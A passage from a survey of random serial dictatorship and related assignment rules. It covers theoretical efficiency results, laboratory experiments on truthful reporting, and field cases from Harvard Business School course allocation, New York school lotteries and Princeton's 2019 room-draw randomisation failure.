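The reassuring results also depend on high values being common. Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and Homrighausen (2026), in *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms*, consider values that are 1 with probability $1/n^2$ and 0 otherwise. The whole market then has on average one pair of an agent and an item with value 1, and the optimum nearly always includes it. The rankings reveal little about where it is, since agents who value everything at 0 also submit a complete ranking, in random order. An ordinal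 rule can do no better than give as many agents as possible their first choice. About 63% of the items are somebody's first choice, so the rule expects about $1-1/e$, and its factor is at least

$$\frac{e}{e-1}\approx 1.58$$

in large markets, even if the designer knows the distribution.

A simple rule reaches this limit. Every agent names her favourite item, and each item goes to a random agent among those who named it. The designer hands out the leftover items at the end. With 100 agents, each has a 63.4% chance of getting her favourite, and this is enough to guarantee the factor of 1.58.

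The guarantee covers agents whose values come from different, unknown distributions. One agent's values may be a thousand times another's, and her values for different items may be correlated. It requires only that the agents' values be independent of one another and that each item be equally likely to be an agent's favourite.

The rule is closely related to random serial dictatorship. It is equivalent to drawing a random order and letting each agent take her favourite, with any agent whose favourite has gone waiting until the end. Under random serial dictatorship, she instead takes her next available choice immediately, which may be a later agent's favourite. With 100 agents, each therefore gets her favourite with probability only 50.5% under random serial dictatorship. This is enough to keep the factor below 2, and the example with rare high values shows that the factor approaches 2 in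 large markets. A fixed order can have a factor of $n$, since the last agent may be the only one who cares what she gets, and she gets her favourite with probability $1/n$.

Stepping aside makes the rule untruthful, because an agent who knows that her favourite is popular may do better by naming her second choice. Caragiannis and colleagues note that their rules are Bayesian incentive compatible. If every item is equally likely to be popular, naming a different item does not raise an agent's chance of winning and gets her something she likes less.

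The rule extends to agents who receive several items. An agent with a quota of $b$ names her $b$ favourite items, and the designer excludes agents with larger quotas slightly more often so that they don't crowd out the rest. Each agent still gets each of her favourites with probability at least $1-1/e$.

Akyol (2023), in *Inefficiency of Random Serial Dictatorship under incomplete information*, similarly identifies conditions under which the Random Boston mechanism yields higher welfare than random serial dictatorship when each agent's values are drawn from a distribution that treats all items alike. Random Boston fills first choices by lottery before it considers second choices, as did the kind of rule Harvard adopted in 1977.

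### Many copies of each item

The models so far mostly have one copy of each item, but a school has many identical seats. Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, keep the set of item types fixed and let the number of copies of each grow. They prove that each agent's chances of getting each item under random serial dictatorship then converge with those under the probabilistic serial rule, in which agents eat shares of items.

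In their example there are $q$ copies each of a and b, and $4q$ agents, half of whom prefer a and half b. Under the probabilistic serial rule, each agent gets her favourite with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Under the random order, the first $2q$ agents take everything. If more than $q$ of them prefer a, the extra ones have to take b. Their number fluctuates randomly and is of order $\sqrt q$, so an agent's chance of getting the wrong item is roughly $0.1/\sqrt q$. This chance is 1/12 with one copy of each item, 2% with 25 copies and 1% with 100.

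To explain the general result, Che and Kojima give each agent a random lottery number between 0 and 1 as her arrival time. She gets a seat at a school if she arrives before it fills up and after every school she prefers has filled up. The times at which schools fill up are fixed under the probabilistic serial rule, but under the random order they depend on who arrives early, so school a may fill up before school b in one draw and after it in another. As a result, one agent can end up with b while preferring a, and another with a while preferring b. As the number of seats at each school grows, these times vary less, and in the limit the two rules coincide.

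Vijaykumar (2021), in *Stability and Efficiency of Random Serial Dictatorship*, finds that these times converge for any student preferences when the number of students is much larger than $m \ln m$, where $m$ is the number of schools. For a city with 700 schools and 90,000 students, roughly the size of New York's high school match, $m \ln m$ is about 4,600.

Two rules can give agents similar chances of getting each item and still have very different total distances, because a tiny chance of a very distant item can dominate the total. Charikar and colleagues describe a market with 1,000 agents in which the probabilistic serial rule has a factor above $10^{22}$. Making $q$ copies of every agent and item leaves that factor unchanged, while random serial dictatorship has a factor of at most $1{,}000q$, so the two rules cannot have similar total distances until $q$ exceeds $10^{19}$.

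### Almost always inefficient, but by how much?

*Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship* (Manea, 2009) gives a seemingly contrary result. With one copy of each item and random rankings, the probability that random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient tends to zero as the market grows. In large markets, some other lottery therefore almost always gives some agents better chances and no agent worse ones.

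The proof depends on whether any item can go only to agents who rank it first. If there is no such item, every item sometimes goes to an agent who prefers another one, and following these preferences from item to item leads to a cycle of agents who can all gain by trading their chances of getting the items. In a large market, many agents rank any given item fairly high but not first. There is almost certainly some order in which at least one of them finds everything she prefers already taken and picks that item, so an item that goes only to agents who rank it first is unlikely to exist.

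The two theorems are compatible because Manea asks whether any improvement exists, while Che and Kojima measure how far apart the two rules are. In the example with $q$ copies, the agents can always gain by trading their chances of the wrong item, so the random order is inefficient for every $q$, but the gain shrinks to zero as $q$ grows. Manea gives a similar case with at least three item types whose supply matches their expected popularity, where the share of agents who get their favourite tends to 1 but the probability of ordinal efficiency tends to 0.

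The theorems also mostly concern different markets. Manea stresses that the convergence result applies when each type has many more copies than there are types, and that it gives no bound on the loss otherwise. For markets with many types and few copies, Che and Tercieux show that, under their assumptions about values, the share of agents who could gain more than any fixed amount from such a trade tends to zero.

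*Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* extends the large-market result to other rules by proving that any Pareto optimal deterministic rule is asymptotically efficient when its roles are drawn at random.

### When agents want the same things

When agents have similar preferences, the mean rank is worse, but there is less room to improve on serial dictatorship. If 100 agents have identical rankings, the mean rank is 50.5 under every assignment. Suppose instead that all agents prefer any of 50 good items to any of 50 poor ones, with random rankings within each group. Serial dictatorship then has a mean rank of about 28.6, and no assignment has a mean rank below 26.

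Preferences must be very similar to remove the inefficiency that Manea describes. The result for single copies holds even when some items are more popular than others, as long as the ratio between the most and least popular stays bounded. With ten types in equal supply and many copies of each, the random order becomes ordinally efficient if each type is more than nine times as popular as the next, but not if it is only eight times as popular.

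Preferences can also be correlated because nobody knows in advance which items will be in demand. Che and Kojima show that the two rules still converge then, but generally to an inefficient lottery. Each agent's chances are then an average over several possible patterns of demand, and a school that fills early under one may fill late under another. No truthful rule that treats equals equally avoids this inefficiency in general.

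Serial dictatorship loses the most total value when agents differ systematically in how much they care about which item they get. In an example from Che and Tercieux, half the items are good. Half the agents get an extra value of 1 from a good item, while the rest get none. Everyone also has a random value between 0 and 1 for each item. In a large market, the average value is close to 1.5 if the agents who care about quality choose first. If the others choose first, they take about half of the good items, and the average falls to 1.25. (The paper gives 1, which would require them to take all the good items.) A random order gives an average in between.

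The bad markets of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, where the random order loses a factor of order $\sqrt n$, combine this difference in intensity with large groups of agents competing for the same favourite item. The models in this section generate such markets with at most negligible probability, because they assume either that agents' values come from the same distribution or that every item is equally likely to be an agent's favourite.

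## Laboratory experiments and records of real lotteries

The average-case results use preferences generated by a formula and assume that everyone reports honestly. Laboratory experiments can test honesty directly because the researcher sets the payment for each item and so knows each participant's honest ranking. Records from universities and school systems show what real people want, and sometimes show whether the office in charge drew the order at random.

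### Are people honest when honesty is best?

In 2015, Li tested serial dictatorship on 144 Ohio State University students in groups of four. In each round the computer drew four different cash prizes from $0, $0.25, $0.50, $0.75, $1.00 and $1.25 and showed them to all four players. Each player also learned her priority score, a random number from 1 to 10, and players with higher scores went first.

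In half the groups, players submitted ranked lists at the same time, and the computer then chose for each player from her list. In the other half, players took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Everyone played ten rounds. The instructions gave no advice on how to play.

If everyone plays her best strategy, both versions give the largest prize to the first player, the next largest to the second, and so on. Li counted the games that ended differently. In 2017 he repeated the comparison with 404 new participants, who played a single round for prizes twelve times as large.

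| Games that did not end as honest play would | Lists in advance | Choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Rounds 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| All ten rounds | 36% | 7% |
| One round, prizes of $0 to $15 | 40% | 8% |

Players still made mistakes when the stakes were higher. In the single round, a third of the lists were wrong, and the players who submitted them lost an average of $2.30, when the average prize was $7.50. Li cites a similar experiment by Luyao Zhang and Dan Levin in which 37% of the games with lists went wrong.

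People misreported more often than the share of games with wrong results suggests. In the ten-round version, 29% of the lists contained an error. If the errors were independent, about three quarters of the games would have included at least one, but only 36% ended with the wrong result. Many false lists are harmless. The most common error was to list the second-largest prize first and the largest second. If the other players are honest, this costs money only when the player goes first, because otherwise the largest prize is already taken. Some players with low scores may have realized that their lists hardly mattered.

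All four players ranked the prizes in the same order, and the group always shared the same total. A mistake therefore moved money from one player to another, and the experiment could not measure any loss of total value. Choosing in turn was also very easy, because players only had to find the largest number on the screen, which is simpler than comparing forty floor plans under a time limit, as a student might have to do.

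Mistakes also occur when much more is at stake. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) collects evidence from the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns American medical graduates to hospital training posts. In practice, applicants do best by submitting their true preferences, and the programme tells them so. Still, 17% of applicants in a survey said they had submitted a false list. Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek paid medical students who had just been through the match to play an experimental version, and 23% submitted false lists. The match does not use serial dictatorship, but like Li's first version it collects lists in advance.

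Researchers struggle to tell a mistake from an unusual taste when they cannot see what people want. One exception is a degree programme that students can enter with or without a scholarship. Some students rank the version without the scholarship higher, even when the matching rule is truthful.

### What makes choosing in turn easier

Li's explanation is that a player who chooses in turn does not need to reason about what others might do, which makes the rule obviously strategy-proof. But choosing in turn also lets her watch the procedure unfold and see which prizes have gone, and this could help her even if the theory were wrong.

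Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these causes in *Obviousness around the Clock* (2022). An online atlas lists the paper as the only replication of Li's study, with a mixed outcome. They studied the auctions from Li's experiment but not serial dictatorship. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending-clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Bidding up to one's true value is best in both, but this is obvious in Li's sense only in the clock auction.

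Experiments in Berlin tested both formats and three hybrids. In the first hybrid, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock apply them, without being able to act. The second was the same, except that the clock also showed how many bidders remained. In the third, bidders acted live on a clock that hid this number. Each format had 66 to 72 participants, who bid in groups of four over 20 auctions.

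The original difference between the two formats reappeared almost exactly. After the first three rounds, showing the clock alone accounted for about half of the improvement, and seeing live when others dropped out accounted for nearly 40%. The remaining 12% came from bidding live, the only change the theory requires, and was not statistically significant.

In the first round, however, bids under the two live formats were off by about 6 to 10 euros on average, compared with 12 to 15 euros under the three sealed-bid formats. By the second round, bids in the sealed-bid formats that showed a clock were about as accurate as the live bids had been in the first. A student who enters a room lottery once a year is usually more like a first-round bidder than an experienced one, so the theory may matter more for housing offices than the later rounds suggest. Familiarity may also explain the early advantage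 of live bidding, since people have seen ascending auctions before. When the researchers added an unfamiliar twist to every format, live bidding gave no advantage even at the start, although by then the participants had already played ten ordinary auctions.

We cannot tell from auction experiments alone how much of Li's result for serial dictatorship comes from presentation. His players learned after each round which prize they had won and their place in the order, yet in rounds 6 to 10 those who submitted lists still made mistakes far more often than those who chose in turn. If presentation explains most of the difference, though, a housing office that needs lists in advance could get part of the benefit of choosing in turn by showing students a trial run in which each list is applied step by step.

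Presentation and complexity also affect how people play when two rules are equivalent in theory. Random serial dictatorship and trading from random endowments give the same lottery if everyone reports their preferences truthfully. Schmelzer (2018), in *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms*, compared them in the laboratory and found that random serial dictatorship did better because more participants played their best strategy.

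### Tenants who stay out of the lottery

Many universities let a student who already has a room either keep it or give it up and enter the lottery. The rule stays truthful for students who enter, but they can end up with a worse room than the one they gave up. Chen and Sönmez (2002, *Improving Efficiency of On-Campus Housing*) named Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Michigan, Northwestern and Pennsylvania among the universities using this rule, and tested it against one that removes the risk.

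In the alternative, people again choose in a random order, but when someone asks for a room whose tenant has not yet chosen, that tenant moves to the front of the queue. If several tenants ask for one another's rooms in a loop, each gets the room she asked for. A tenant therefore never ends up with a room she likes less than her own. This is a form of top trading cycles and is also truthful.

In the basic market, eight tenants and four newcomers shared 12 houses of eight types. Each participant earned between $1 and $15, depending on the type of house she received, and knew only her own payoffs. The tenants' own houses ranged from their second to their seventh choice. A larger market had five copies of every person and house, and a third market had randomly generated payoffs. The participants were 480 Michigan undergraduates, who each played one round without practice. Chen and Sönmez divided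 the group's total earnings by the total from a Pareto optimal assignment.

| Market | Lottery with a right to stay | Trading rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people, designed payoffs | 75.4% | 88.9% |
| 60 people, the same payoffs | 74.2% | 87.5% |
| 12 people, random payoffs | 87.7% | 93.1% |

In the two markets with designed payoffs, every Pareto optimal assignment has the same total, so plain serial dictatorship would have reached 100% in any order if everyone had entered and reported honestly. The whole shortfall came from tenants who stayed out and people who misreported. In the first market, the approximation factor (the optimal total divided by the total achieved) was about 1.33 for the lottery with a right to stay and about 1.12 for the trading rule. With random payoffs, different Pareto optimal assignments have different totals, so Chen and Sönmez used an average as the benchmark, and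 one session scored 104%.

Only 46.9% of the tenants entered the lottery, while 78.8% took part in the trading rule. Every tenant whose own house was worth $10 or more stayed out of the lottery. This was sensible for most of them, since a tenant with a $12 house had little to gain and could have ended up with a $1 house. Tenants never gain by staying out of the trading rule, yet about half of those with houses worth $12 or more stayed out. Chen and Sönmez suggest that some were content with what they had and did not think it worth the effort to understand the instructions.

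Participants were about equally truthful under the two rules, with 73.5% submitting truthful lists in the lottery and 70.9% in the trading rule. Nearly two thirds of the false lists moved up house types that had a vacancy, as if a vacant house were easier to get. The gap in earnings therefore seems to come mostly from participation. Truthfulness, which most of the theory requires, ensures that a tenant cannot gain by lying once she has given up her room, but it does not make giving up the room safe.

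This result is of little use for measuring the total value lost when there are no tenants, because Chen and Sönmez chose payoffs that made every Pareto optimal assignment equally good. For that question they cite an earlier experiment by Mark Olson and David Porter, based on assigning time slots on the antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network. Auctions produced efficient assignments and serial dictatorship was significantly less efficient, but the auctions left participants with less after they had paid.

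### Course schedules at Harvard Business School

Field data can let researchers study real preferences instead of invented payoffs. Harvard Business School allocates about 9,000 seats in elective courses to about 900 second-year students each year. Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, studied the allocation procedure using data from 2005–06.

The school uses a draft in which students rank courses and a computer gives each student one course per round for ten rounds. The order of students is random in the first round and reverses in each later round. As with any rule under which people take turns, a student can gain by lying. She moves popular courses up her list and unpopular ones down to avoid using an early pick on a course that will still have seats later.

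Researchers normally see only the lists that students submit, but this school had also surveyed the students about their preferences, and Budish and Cantillon argue that the answers were honest. The submitted lists differed from the survey answers in the way expected of strategic students, and 82.2% of the students submitted lists consistent with a best response to the others. With both sets of rankings, Budish and Cantillon could calculate what honest lists would have produced and simulate random serial dictatorship, in which each student chooses all ten of her courses in a single turn.

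| | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of the ten courses |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, if everyone were honest | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft, as students actually play it | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship, honest lists | 47% | 8.94 |

A student who got her ten favourite courses would have an average rank of 5.5. Lying left nearly half of the students clearly worse off than honest play would have, and only 5% clearly better off. A computer search found trades that would have helped some students and harmed none, involving 84% of the students and 15% of the seats. The share who got their favourite course fell so much because a student can misreport her favourite only by ranking it lower, and then she sometimes misses it.

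Even so, the draft worked better than the truthful rule, random serial dictatorship. Under that rule, about 117 of the 900 students would have lost their favourite course. Budish and Cantillon found that a large majority of students would do better under the draft, whether they care most about their top courses or about the average rank of the courses they get. The published article, Budish and Cantillon (2012), also concludes that welfare is higher under the draft, and proposes a new draft that reduces the harm from strategic behaviour.

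### Why taking a whole schedule hurts those who choose late

Budish and Cantillon call the cause "callousness". A student who chooses early takes her second, third and tenth choices without considering whether they are someone else's first choice.

Suppose that two students each need two of four courses, with one seat in each. Student 1 ranks them a, b, c, d, and student 2 ranks them b, a, c, d. Both value their first to fourth choices at 10, 6, 2 and 1. If student 1 goes first, the results are:

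| | Student 1 gets | Student 2 gets | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole schedule in one turn | a and b, worth 16 | c and d, worth 3 | 19 |
| Draft in the order 1-2-2-1 | a and d, worth 11 | b and c, worth 12 | 23 |

Under serial dictatorship, student 1 takes b because it is worth 5 more to her than d. This leaves student 2 worse off by 9, the difference in value between b and d for that student. Student 1 will not give up b for anything student 2 holds, so the assignment is Pareto optimal. But before the draw for who goes first, each student expects 9.5 under serial dictatorship and 11.5 under the draft. The example assumes honest reports, and in this case neither student can gain by lying.

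These are expected values, so the loss does not depend on risk aversion, though risk-averse students would mind the gap between 16 and 3 even more. When each agent needs only one item, an early chooser can directly displace only one later agent, and does so to get her best remaining item. When each student picks ten courses, an early chooser cares less about most of her picks, yet each may be the favourite of someone who has not yet chosen.

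Designers cannot easily fix this while keeping the rule truthful. Only quota rules are truthful, nonbossy and neutral, and giving larger quotas to students who choose late does not help when every student needs ten courses.

Harvard has never run random serial dictatorship for these courses, so the comparison relies on a simulation that assumes every student reports honestly. The laboratory evidence suggests that some students would have made mistakes, which would probably make the rule look worse. The comparison also covers only one year at one school and depends on students having answered the survey honestly.

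The survey also did not ask how much students value each course or how they feel about combinations of courses. Budish and Cantillon had to assume a link between rankings and values, and they tried two. The highest possible total value is unknown, so nobody can convert the 47% and the 8.94 into an approximation factor.

### New York's school lotteries

Schools usually give each child one seat, so the callousness that can arise when people choose bundles is not a concern. The main loss a designer could hope to avoid without knowing numerical values is inefficiency as judged before the draw, which the probabilistic serial rule removes. In *Lotteries in Student Assignment*, Pathak (2006) studied the design of school lotteries using New York City's high school match.

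Che and Kojima report that Pathak compared random serial dictatorship with the probabilistic serial rule using data on about 8,000 New York students. Many students had better chances under the probabilistic serial rule, but the difference was small. This fits the theorem that the two rules converge as the number of seats at each school grows, and suggests that a real market can be large enough for the theorem to be useful.

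A designer in this position would gain little by giving up truthfulness. The comparison may even make the probabilistic serial rule look better than it is, because it applies the rule to lists students submitted under another procedure, and some students might have an incentive to change their lists under the new rule. Like the Harvard study, it uses rankings and does not measure how much the students valued their schools. A small average change in the chances of getting each school would also hide any large loss for a few children who care a great deal.

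### Princeton's room draw

The guarantees for random serial dictatorship assume a properly drawn order. Princeton University assigns rooms by giving groups of students times at which to choose, with seniors generally going before juniors. In the 2017–18 academic year it switched to software from CBORD, which generated the orders for 2018 and 2019.

On 8 April 2019, a student told the housing office that the room draw order looked similar to the previous year's. The university's director of housing acknowledged the problem in an email, *Response to Room Draw Randomization Concern* (Johnson, 2019). Students who had stayed in the same group were more likely than expected to have times in the same order as the year before. Johnson estimated that the problem directly affected about 220 students, all about to start their final year.

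In *How Princeton Housing Screwed Up (Massively)*, Princeton students Chang and Song (2019) published their own analysis of the lists and the code behind the draw. They found that hundreds of groups kept exactly the same relative order from 2018 to 2019. A fair lottery would keep even ten groups in the same order only once in about 3.6 million draws. These groups also appeared in the same order in two separate 2019 draws, one for ordinary upperclass rooms and one for students living independently of the university's dining arrangements.

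They also found that larger groups tended to have earlier times. Among groups of seniors in 2019, each extra member moved a group forward by about 3% of the whole list. That puts a group of eight about 22 percentage points ahead of a student drawing alone, which is a large gap because seniors fill only about the first half of the list. Chang and Song suspected that the software had drawn individual students and then placed each student's whole group. With one group of eight and one person alone, the group would then come first with probability 8/9, instead of 1/2 if the software drew groups. When they simulated this mistake, they found a similar pattern.

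According to the university's email, which does not mention group size, the cause of the repeated order was still unknown. The evidence for the repeated order is strong because both sides found it in the lists. The explanation for the advantage of large groups is a plausible guess that fits the data.

The rule stayed truthful because the order did not depend on the room preferences students reported, and each year's assignment could still be Pareto optimal. But because of the failure, the rule no longer treated students equally or guaranteed each of them at least a $k/n$ chance of getting one of their $k$ favourite rooms.

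Repeating an order is a less obvious fault than weighting it. If the 2018 order was random, then before that draw every group had the same chance of a good place in both years. But the two years' orders were not independent, so a group that chose late in 2018 was bound to choose late among its peers in 2019. An office that wants to even out luck over time can reverse the order instead, as Caspari proposed for autumn and spring teaching assignments.

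Both faults also gave students a reason to choose their group strategically, which the theory of truthful room rankings does not cover. The order repeated only for groups that stayed the same, so an unlucky group would have done well to change its membership before the second draw. If larger groups went earlier, a student who wanted to live alone had a reason to register with seven others. Students who knew about the faults could have moved ahead of those who did not.

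The Daily Princetonian's *U. claims error in room draw process, provides compensation to affected students* (2019) reports that the student government president said redoing the draw to correct the error was not feasible, partly because many students had already chosen rooms and meal plans. The university kept the order and took $1,000 off the housing fees of affected seniors in the lower half of their class's draw.

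Concerned students then asked for a joint committee to audit the software. The *Room draw reform petition* (2019), published in The Daily Princetonian, alleged that the housing office had dismissed warnings about suspicious patterns in 2018 and again a month before the 2019 draw. For 2020 the office replaced the company's lottery with its own. Song compared the 2020 order with the 2019 order and found almost no correlation, and no effect of group size, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Student analysis, USG report say Room Draw 2020 is fair* (2020).

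The students needed two lists to discover the repeated order, because any one order is as likely as any other in a fair lottery. Choosing in turn does not let students check the lottery, because they cannot see how the office set their places in the queue. Chen and Sönmez avoided this problem in their experiment by asking volunteers to come to the front and draw numbered ping-pong balls from an urn.
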